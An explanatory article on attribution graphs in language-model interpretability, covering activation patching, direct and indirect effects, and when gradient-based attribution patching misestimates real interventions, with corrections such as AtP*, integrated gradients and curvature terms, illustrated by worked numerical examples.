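# Linear approximations and pruning in attribution graphs of language models

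## What does it mean for one part of a model to cause an answer?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one answer to one prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal activity, and its arrows show how these pieces influence one another and, in the end, the word the model produced. The graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what a neural network's weights compute. In a large model, measuring every influence by experiment would take billions of runs, so researchers estimate the influences with linear approximations and then prune the graph, deleting the nodes and arrows with the smallest estimated influence. Either step can leave a real cause out of the graph. This matters most when someone concludes that the model did not use some mechanism because its node is missing.

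### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, which the layers change only by adding to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer *l* as

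z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z is the residual stream at some position, a is what the layer's attention adds and m is what its MLP adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

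Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads, and each head has two parts. The QK part (for query and key) compares the current position with itself and earlier positions, and gives each a weight that determines how much the head copies from it. The OV part (for output and value) determines what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head's output at position i is the sum, over all positions j up to i, of a(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV, where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, a(i,j) is the attention weight and W_OV is a fixed matrix. The output would be a linear function of x if the attention weights were constant, but the QK part computes them from x too.

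An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer reads the residual stream at each position separately, passes it through a large set of neurons with a nonlinear response, and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model normalizes (rescales) the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

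Probability is a poor measure of a component's influence because the softmax exponentiates the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer to measure the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, because components can add to or subtract from it more or less independently of its starting value.

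### Activation patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated which parts of GPT-2 small lead it to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits. The task has since become a standard example.

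One could delete a part by setting its output to zero and see what breaks. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on the usual one; Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. Activation patching replaces the activation with a value the model really does produce on another prompt. Take the sentence above as the clean prompt, and pair it with a contrast prompt that differs in one controlled way: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". Run the model on the contrast prompt and save its internal activations. Then run it on the clean prompt, overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value, let everything downstream recompute, and see how far the output has moved. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n as

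I(n) = L(M(x | n ← n(x′))) − L(M(x))

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the contrast prompt, M the model and L the metric, and the arrow marks the overwriting. To use invented numbers, suppose L is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If it stands at 3.5 in the untouched run and at 1.0 after the patch, the component's effect is −2.5.

The result of patching depends on the contrast prompt. The two sentences above are identical up to the comma, and a transformer's activations at one position depend only on that position and earlier ones. Every activation before the comma is therefore the same in both runs, so patching any of them has no effect. That includes the activations at the first "Mary", the word the model has to copy. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences with three unrelated random names, and with a contrast like that the same positions can show an effect. As Heimersheim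 and Nanda explain, patching traces the difference between two prompts, so an effect of zero means only that a component carries none of that difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt gave different interpretability results.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the clean prompt into the contrast run. Writing contrast activations into the clean run shows which components the answer needs, whereas writing clean activations into the contrast run shows which ones are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that fires only if A and B are both intact. Damaging either A or B in the clean run stops C from firing, so both look important. Restoring only one of them in the contrast run does nothing, so both look irrelevant. If C needs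 only one of the two, the results swap, and damaging A alone has no effect because B is still enough to make C fire. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads copy the name to the output only after the experimenters knock out the heads that normally do so. "Patching" without qualification usually means contrast into clean, the direction Kramár and colleagues use, which is known to miss backup components.

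### Direct, indirect and total effects

A simple example has three nodes: an early attention head A, a later head B, and the output Y, which is the logit difference. Arrows run from A to Y, from A to B, and from B to Y. A can therefore influence the answer directly or through B, and there are three effects to measure.

- The total effect is what ordinary patching gives: overwrite A, let B recompute, read off the change in Y.
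- For the direct effect, Y receives A's patched value while B keeps the value it had in the clean run.
- For the indirect effect, Y receives A's clean value, but B takes the value it would have had if A had been patched.

These definitions come from the statistics of causation. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives a classic example in which the direct and indirect effects oppose each other. A contraceptive pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. A study of the total effect alone could therefore find very little.

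McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, partly compensating for the change. Heimersheim and Nanda estimated that the compensation is about 0.7 of the original contribution. Suppose A directly adds 3 logits to Y and B compensates at this rate. Patching A removes the 3 logits, B adds 2.1, and Y falls by only 0.9. The direct effect is −3, the indirect effect is +2.1 and the total effect is −0.9, so A may rank high by direct effect but low by total effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, direct and total effects correlated poorly across layers except near the end of the network.

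In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in GPT-2 models, reports that this held approximately for the most influential heads of GPT-2 small, although nothing guarantees it in that model. Pearl gives an example where it fails completely. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, the patient stays ill, so there is no direct effect. If the patient gets aspirin without the drug, and aspirin alone cures nothing, the patient also stays ill, so there is no indirect effect. Yet treatment cures the patient, because the whole effect comes from the interaction between the drug and aspirin, which a linear model has no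 term for.

Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which intermediate components the graph includes. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with path patching, which sends a patched value along selected routes only. They counted routes through MLP layers as direct, but not routes through other heads. McGrath and colleagues counted only what a layer adds to the final residual stream. The two methods can give different direct effects for the same head, and both can be correct.

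### Circuits, features and the price of testing everything

The three-node picture extends to the whole model if every component at every token position is a node, with an edge wherever the output of one is an immediate input to another. Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour. Their circuit has 26 heads. In its main path, heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. "S-Inhibition" heads at the end of the sentence pick up that signal and steer the "Name Mover" heads away from "John". The Name Mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Because the model computes its next-token logits from the last position only, the heads at the second "John" have no direct effect and act entirely through other heads.

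Heads and neurons are not always good units for such a graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons. They use features as nodes instead. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs, and researchers try to label it with a meaning, such as "the text is in the middle of an acronym". The features come from a separately trained network called a transcoder.

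Patching every node becomes impractical in large models, because each node needs its own run of the model for each prompt pair. The 26 heads of the name circuit make up 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position in GPT-2 small, so there are about 2,400 combinations in total, and testing them all takes little compute. For Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand runs per second, which would be very fast for a model of that size, one prompt pair would take a month. Averaging over many pairs multiplies the time (their own small set of name sentences has 120), and testing edges takes longer still, because there are far more edges than nodes.

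Researchers can run fewer patches by starting with whole layers and then examining the parts of only those that matter, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. But patching a whole layer can hide effects that offset each other. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that head 10.0 pushes the output towards the right name while head 10.7 pushes against it, so patching the entire layer would mostly show their net effect. Using features limits the number of components to test, since only about a hundred are active at each position in the work of Ameisen and colleagues, but a short prompt can still have millions of edges between them.

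Attribution patching is one of three shortcuts, each of which fails in a different way. It uses gradients instead of interventions, multiplying each activation difference by the slope of the metric at that activation. This scores every component at once from two forward runs of the model and one backward run. The scores are inaccurate where the output responds differently to large changes than to tiny ones. Actually patching the top-ranked components reveals any whose scores are too high, but it misses false negatives, which are components with large real effects and low scores.

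Ameisen and colleagues take the more drastic step of freezing nonlinearities. They replace the MLP layers with transcoders and hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values on the prompt, which makes the influences between features linear. The graph therefore omits causes that work by changing where a head attends, such as the S-Inhibition heads, however strong they are.

Pruning then removes the parts of the graph with little estimated influence. This is usually harmless, but a weak path can still decide the answer when two candidates are nearly tied, and many weak paths can add up to a strong effect. A researcher who suspects such a loss can keep more nodes and check again. Keeping more nodes will not recover an influence on the attention weights, because the frozen model holds those weights fixed.

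## When does the gradient estimate differ from the real intervention?

A patch overwrites one activation and leaves everything before it unchanged. If the change is small, the metric should respond almost linearly, and finding the slope takes far less computation than rerunning the model for every component. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda based the method on this argument. He recommended it as a fast way to find components worth patching, and expected researchers to patch those afterwards.

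### The estimate and its cost

Treat the metric M as a function of a single activation. Its value on the clean prompt is a, its value on the contrast prompt is a′, and δ = a′ − a is the change that the patch makes. In this notation, the real effect that activation patching measures is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A Taylor series approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there: the slope, then the curvature, then finer terms. Attribution patching keeps only the slope, which makes it a first-order expansion:

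Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) contains one slope for each number in the activation. Each slope is the rate at which the metric changes when only that number changes slightly. The estimate multiplies each slope by the change in its number and adds up the products. For example, suppose an activation has a single entry, which goes from 2.0 to 3.5, and the slope is −0.4. The estimated effect is then 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6.

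Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, works backwards from the metric and finds the slopes for every activation in a single pass. The whole procedure therefore needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the contrast prompt and one backward pass, plus a subtraction and a few multiplications for each component. Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

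The same arithmetic works for edges. A component reads the residual stream, which is the sum of all earlier outputs, so the edge from an early component u to a later component v is one term in that sum. Patching the edge swaps this term in what v reads and leaves it alone for every other reader. The estimate is

Δ̂(u→v) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · ∇M(input of v)

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the contrast prompt, and the gradient counts only the metric's dependence on the residual stream through v. Both factors are vectors of the same length, and a matrix multiplication scores many pairs of components at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a way of finding circuits, which they call edge attribution patching. They average the size of each edge's score over many prompt pairs, sort the edges and keep the top k.

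The direction of the patch can also affect the estimate. Nanda patched clean activations into the contrast run and took the gradient at the contrast prompt, while Kramár and colleagues patched contrast activations into the clean run and took the gradient at the clean prompt. If the model's response is nonlinear between the two activation values, the gradients at the two ends usually differ, and so do the sizes of the estimates.

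The gradient estimate is useless for metrics whose gradient is zero at the clean run. KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, is one such metric. It is never negative, and it is zero when the clean run is compared with itself, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Every component therefore gets a score of exactly zero, whatever its real effect. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics such as the logit difference.

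With a usable metric, the error consists of all the terms that come after the slope. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how fast each slope changes as each number in the activation changes. δᵀHδ is the curvature along the direction of the patch. Φ(δ) is the remainder, and its size is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch and L₃ limits how fast the curvature changes along the way. If a patch doubles in length, the estimate doubles, the curvature term grows fourfold and the limit on the remainder grows eightfold. This fits Nanda's results on the name task in GPT-2 small, where the estimates were good for the outputs of single heads and most whole layers, but bad for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream, where a patch replaces everything at a position.

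### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each position a score, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one position's key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is that position's score relative to the others. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

Suppose the score s is 6 on the clean prompt, so the attention weight is σ(6) = 0.9975, and the patch lowers s to 0, where the weight is 0.5. The weight really changes by about −0.50. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which at s = 6 is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or roughly 0.0025. Multiplying this by the change in score, −6, gives an estimate of about −0.015, which is about 34 times too small. If the logit changed by 4 per unit of attention weight, the patch would lower it by about 2, but the estimated drop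 would be only 0.06.

Patching in the opposite direction makes the estimate too large. At s = 0 the slope is 0.25, so raising the score to 6 gives an estimated change of +1.5. This is three times the real change and would push the weight above its maximum of 1. The error is small when the patch stays in the steep part of the curve. If the weight goes from 0.3 to 0.7, the estimated change is 0.36 instead of 0.40.

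Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in Pythia-12B. Their clean prompt named the city Barcelona and asked for its country, and the contrast prompt did the same for Beijing. They patched the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads at every position, and compared each node's rank by real effect with its rank by gradient. The nodes that the gradient ranked far too low were mostly queries and keys, and patching many of these changed an attention weight by a large amount. Values and outputs do not pass through the head's softmax, so this particular error does not affect them.

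The softmax also weakens gradients by redistributing attention. Because the weights add up to 1, whatever weight one position loses goes to the others. Let w(j) be the attention weight on position j and g(j) the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the score of position j is then

w(j) × (g(j) − Σ w(k)g(k))

where the sum runs over all positions. The bracket compares what attention to position j is worth with the average over everything the head attends to. If two positions carry the same information, and the head splits its attention evenly between them, the bracket is close to zero for both. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that this makes the slope with respect to the score nearly vanish, even when the slope with respect to the weight is large.

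When either of two positions can supply a head with the same information, the gradient correctly estimates that patching one key has little effect. Lowering one attention score leaves the output almost unchanged because the other position takes over the lost attention. Measuring the head's contribution requires suppressing both scores at once, so patching the keys one by one would miss it too. Restoring one activation at a time also misses a component that needs two inputs together if the contrast run lacks both. Nanda points out that a gradient measures the effect of varying one activation while everything else stays fixed, so it has no term for interactions between activations.

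### Paths that cancel

The estimate of a total effect can be far off even when the estimate for each path is nearly right, if the effects along those paths nearly cancel. For example, suppose a head has a direct effect of −3 logits on the answer and an indirect effect of +2.7 through later heads that compensate for it, for a total of −0.3. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but 10% too high for the indirect effect, at +2.97, the estimated total is −0.03, a tenth of the true value.

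Kramár and colleagues found signs that cancellation between direct and indirect effects distorts the gradient estimate for some MLP neurons in Pythia-12B. They examined three neurons that had large real effects and very low gradient scores, but ranked much higher when the gradient was blocked one layer at a time. For each neuron, they divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. A ratio far above 1 means that downstream effects cancel most of the direct effect. Two of the neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, whereas the median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. An error of less than a quarter in the indirect effect is enough to bring the whole estimate to zero at a ratio of 5.35, and an error of less than a tenth is enough at 12.2.

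The remaining neuron had no direct effect. If cancellation explains its low score, the opposing effects must run through different later components. Three neurons are little evidence, and cancellation also depends heavily on the prompts. A neuron whose effects cancel on one prompt pair may have a clear net effect on another, which is why blocking gradients helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs. They take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative scores on different pairs don't cancel.

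Compensation can also make the gradient estimate too large. When Nanda ran attribution patching on the name task, some of the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small showed up as important. Under the full patch, the later heads adjust their attention and largely make up for the change, so the real effect is small. The gradient at the starting point does not include all of that adjustment, so it can be large. Nanda considers this useful because the gradient then identifies a redundant head that ordinary patching would miss.

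### Curvature further down the network

Patching the output of an attention head changes the network after that head's own softmax, so any error in the gradient estimate must come from later parts: other heads' attention, the MLP neurons, the normalization steps, and the final softmax if the metric is a probability. Zhang and Wang argue that these later parts are the main source of error for neurons too.

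In three families of models, the curvature of the metric as a function of a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. The metric's curvature includes the effects of everything the network does with that neuron afterwards. Correcting the gradient estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, which is worse than no correction.

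Their other measurements support a narrower claim. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error for neurons was 35.4 per cent when they took the gradient at the neuron's input, before its activation function, and 6.2 per cent when they took it at the output. Setting a neuron's input to its contrast value and setting its output to its contrast value do exactly the same thing to the rest of the network. Most of the error at the input therefore seems to come from the neuron's own activation function. The low correlation has a possible explanation in the chain rule. If z is the neuron's input and f its activation function, the curvature of the metric with respect to z is

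M″ × f′(z)² + M′ × f″(z)

where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The local curvature f″(z) enters only after multiplication by M′, which measures how much the neuron matters and varies greatly from one neuron to another. Zhang and Wang compared the network's curvature with f″(z) alone. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to take gradients at neuron outputs because the metric is closer to linear there. Downstream curvature remains the explanation for errors at the outputs of heads and neurons, where no local nonlinearity is left.

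Normalization adds another error when the patch is large. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. Lengthening the vector therefore doesn't change what the layer reads, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Suppose a patch replaces the whole vector just before the final normalization. Suppose also that the clean and contrast vectors have equal length and are at right angles, and that after rescaling they give logit differences of +3.5 and −3.5, so the real effect of the patch is −7. The patch adds the contrast vector and removes the clean one, but removing the clean vector is a movement along its own direction, where the gradient is zero. The estimate counts only the addition and comes to −3.5, half the real effect. The error shrinks as the two vectors become more similar. Nanda had expected estimates for the residual stream to be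 nearly perfect close to the last layer, where little computation remains, and was surprised that normalization made them inaccurate.

He also guessed that the method would work better near the end of a network than near the start, since an early activation passes through more nonlinear steps on its way to the output. Zhang and Wang found support for this in GPT-2 small. Their median estimate of L₃, which reflects how quickly the curvature changes, fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B did not show this steady decline, so the pattern may depend on the architecture.

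### How closely do scores and real effects agree?

Syed and colleagues plotted the gradient estimate against the real effect for every edge in a small model, a four-layer transformer without MLP layers that completes the descriptions of arguments in Python code. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit on the estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the real effects. The line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects. For the edge with the highest estimate, they moved the activation step by step from its clean to its contrast value and measured the metric at each step. The metric rose steeply and then flattened out, so the slope at the beginning greatly overstated the total rise.

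The same scores still did well at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which tests each edge in a model with a real patch and deletes those that barely matter. They used three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out a circuit. As they loosened each method's cutoff, they measured how many of the known edges it recovered and how many wrong ones it included. Edge attribution patching did better on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence as its metric did better on the third.

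Both results can hold because recovering a circuit only requires a cutoff that separates the right edges from the rest. Suppose four edges have real effects of 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and scores of 0.5, 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1. R² is close to zero because the edge with the highest score has a fairly small effect, but a score cutoff of 0.3 keeps the two edges with the largest effects and drops the others, which is a perfect result. R² also compares the scores with patching effects, whereas the circuit test compares them with hand-drawn subgraphs, which Syed and colleagues call imperfect. A method can therefore match the hand-drawn circuit without matching the effect of each edge. Even an accurate patch can make an edge in the circuit look unimportant if other parts of the model compensate when it is patched.

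Zhang and Wang measured the gap between estimated and real effects on larger and newer models, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each of fourteen model-task pairs, they averaged the errors in the scores of the five components with the largest real effects, then divided by the range of real effects. The errors were 15 to 22 per cent on name sentences, 7 to 44 per cent on sentences where the model must continue with a later year than the one given, and 42 to 69 per cent on factual questions. The differences between tasks come partly from the contrast prompts. They swapped one name for another in the name sentences but replaced a token with a random one in the other two tasks, which often changes the activations more.

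The components with the largest effects also tend to have the largest errors. On the 55 factual prompts for Pythia-410M, the median error was 4 per cent across all attention heads and 69 per cent for the top five. The two figures have different denominators, but that can't explain such a wide gap. The error formula suggests a cause, because its curvature term grows with the square of the activation change, and heads with large effects often have large changes.

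The gradient estimates predicted the ranking of heads better than the sizes of their effects, though the accuracy of the ranking varied. After Zhang and Wang averaged each head's scores over the prompts, Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The scores therefore put between about two thirds and 86 per cent of all pairs of heads in the right order. Zhang and Wang call the overall ranking strong, but a high τ did not guarantee that the scores identified the most important heads. Gemma-2-2B had the highest τ on factual prompts, but its five highest-scoring heads included only 47 per cent of the five with the largest real effects. This overlap was 31 per cent for Pythia-410M on factual prompts and between 70 and 88 per cent on the name and year tasks.

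### Errors that later tests catch, and errors they miss

Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. Patching the highest-scoring components exposes the overestimated ones with one extra run each, so Kramár and colleagues treat overestimates as a minor nuisance. The only sure way to find a false negative is to patch everything, which the gradient was meant to avoid. The gradient produced many false negatives on the Barcelona prompt, and each can greatly lengthen a complete search, because the search has to test every node ranked above it first. In the saturation example, the direction of patching determines the type of error. Starting from the saturated weight makes the score 34 times too small, so the component disappears from the list, while starting from the unsaturated weight makes the score three times too large, which a later test corrects.

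The gradient estimate can be far too small for an important head. On 50 name sentences, Zhang and Wang ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by their real effect and again by their gradient score. Head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) had the seventh-largest real effect, 0.765, but its score was only 0.174, which ranked 27th. They attribute the low score to the size of the head's activation, which makes the patch long and the curvature term large. The two rankings otherwise agreed closely, with 25 heads in the top 26 of both. But Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task has 26 heads, and a researcher who kept that many by score would have left out L4H11.

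Testing the 30 highest-scored heads would have caught it, and testing every head in a 144-head model takes little compute. With billions of neuron nodes, only a tiny fraction can be tested, and a node that should rank seventh but gets a score four times too small may have thousands of others above it.

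## Can the gradient estimate be corrected without testing every component?

Researchers have tried to correct the gradient estimate by taking gradients at more points between the clean and contrast values, by changing how the backward pass treats particular nonlinear steps, and by patching a small sample of components to learn how far off the estimates are. These corrections greatly reduce the error on some tasks but barely help on others, and a few make it worse. None of them guarantees that a component with a low score has a small effect. Most of the evidence also comes from each method's inventors, who chose the tests and the methods to compare against.

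### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues made two changes to attribution patching and named the result AtP*. One change deals with saturated attention, where the slope at the clean value is almost zero and the estimate misses a large change in the attention weight. AtP* computes the softmax instead of approximating it. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Save the head's query from the contrast run, and its keys and attention weights from the clean run.
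2. Combine the contrast query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that the head would have after the patch.
3. Subtract the clean weights and multiply the differences by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.

In the earlier example of a saturated head, the patch lowered the weight from 0.9975 to 0.5, and each unit of weight contributed 4 logits. The plain gradient gives a drop of 0.06 logits. Recomputing the weight gives a drop of 0.4975 × 4 = 1.99 logits, which is correct if the rest of the network responds linearly.

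Keys are harder to correct, because a change to one key affects the attention of its own position and every later one. The computation for the obvious method grows with the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found a version that needs no more computation than the attention step of an ordinary forward pass. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, the correction removed most of the false negatives among the attention nodes.

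### Blocking one layer at a time

The other change, GradDrop, deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. It blocks the gradient at the output of one layer, so that no estimated effect can pass through that layer, and scores every component again. It repeats this for each of the L layers and combines the results:

score(n) = 1/(L − 1) × Σ |estimate for n with layer l blocked|

The earlier head had a direct effect of −3 logits and an estimated indirect effect of +2.97, so its estimated total was −0.03, while the real total was −0.3. If the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of −3. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 leaves the estimate at −0.03. The score is (3 + 34 × 0.03) / 35, or about 0.11, which is almost four times the size of the plain estimate but still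 below the real 0.3.

GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half as many if the passes share intermediate results. It recovered the three Pythia-12B neurons discussed earlier but helps less over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using both GradDrop and the softmax change for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax change for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons. They judged each method by how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the largest nodes, so their results don't show how accurate the estimated sizes are.

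Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors, using their own reimplementation because AtP* has no official code. On Pythia-410M the median error fell from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent for head outputs and from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent for neuron inputs. This is a weak test of the softmax change, which corrects the scores of queries and keys, not head outputs or neurons.

### Averaging the gradient along the patch

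Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, makes no assumption about which step is nonlinear. It moves the activation from its clean to its contrast value in small steps, takes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the whole change:

Δ = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt

Averaging the gradient over steps between the original and patched values gives the exact patching effect as the number of steps goes to infinity, but a few steps are often enough. In the saturated example, the attention score falls from 6 to 0. The slopes of the sigmoid at 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6 are 0.004, 0.015, 0.045, 0.122 and 0.229. Multiplying their average by −6 gives −0.498, which matches the real change in the attention weight to three decimal places.

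Integrating head by head requires a separate path for each component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head make 10,240 backward passes for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head directly gives the exact answer in just 1,024 forward passes, so integrating head by head is useful only as a reference.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids this extra computation by shifting the whole network from clean to contrast values together. At each step, it computes the gradients for all edges with one forward and one backward pass, whatever the size of the model. In Zhang and Wang's timing on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds for 100 examples, compared with 1.6 seconds for the plain gradient. It also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because the gradient of KL divergence is usually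 not zero further along the path.

As Zhang and Wang point out, the scores no longer estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Suppose the output is x × y and the contrast prompt moves both x and y from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output. If x and y move together, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5. If x moves before y, x gets 0 and y gets 1. The scores always add up to the total change of 1, but each component's share depends on the path.

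*EAP-GP* (2025) attributes some of EAP-IG's errors to its straight path between the clean and contrast inputs. That path doesn't depend on the model, so it can run through flat regions where the gradients of some activations are almost zero. EAP-GP replaces it with GradPath, which adjusts to the model at each step to avoid such small gradients. Because the shares depend on the path, avoiding flat regions doesn't by itself make the scores more correct. Only interventions on the resulting circuit can show whether the new path is better.

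### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang proposed adding the next term of the Taylor series to the estimate:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The full Hessian H is far too large to store, but the formula uses only the vector Hδ. After the first backward pass, one can take the dot product of the gradient with δ and run a second backward pass through that calculation to get Hδ. If the patch is long, one can split it into K equal steps and add the slope and curvature terms at each. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

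In the saturated example, the slope gives −0.015 and the curvature adds −0.044. The resulting estimate of −0.059 is still about eight times too small. Five steps give −0.488, close to the real −0.498.

The table shows Zhang and Wang's results on real models. Each number is the percentage error for the five heads with the largest real effects, measured as before. GIM is a different correction that changes the backward pass.

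| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
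| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed more than four fifths of the error. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single step made the error more than twice as large, which Zhang and Wang attribute to the patch being too large for a quadratic approximation. Five steps brought the error only slightly below that of the plain gradient.

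The corrections hardly improved the estimates on the factual tasks, and the reason is unclear. In theory, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction both approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. On the three factual tasks where Zhang and Wang ran both, the two methods ended within half a percentage point of each other, so they seem to have converged to the same values, yet errors of 32 to 64 per cent remained. If coarse steps caused the error, more steps should have reduced it, but on the name task in Pythia-410M the error of integrated gradients was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. The estimates and the reference patches may have measured slightly different interventions. If so, curvature isn't what makes factual recall hard to estimate.

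The cost of this correction is also less clear than it looks. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes for a whole prompt, because one extra pass can handle all components together. But if every component's change enters the same pass, the term for component i is

½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

Correcting the gradient estimate for curvature in one combined pass is fast, but it adds component i's interactions with every other component j to i's own curvature, so the result does not estimate the effect of patching i alone. Isolating i's own curvature takes a separate backward pass for each component, and patching i directly takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass.

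The gradient estimate is already accurate for small enough components. Zhang and Wang tested it on features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. In each of two layers of GPT-2 small, the estimated effects of about 2,500 features correlated with the real effects at 0.9996 or higher, and adding the curvature term cut the small remaining error by more than 80 per cent. Patching a single feature usually changes the residual stream much less than patching a whole layer does.

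### Flagging unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score for each component as the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score near 0 means that the curvature barely changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. For L4H11, the GPT-2 small head that the gradient ranked far too low, the correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and the rank from 27th to 12th. The head's reliability score is therefore 0.230 / 0.174 = 1.32.

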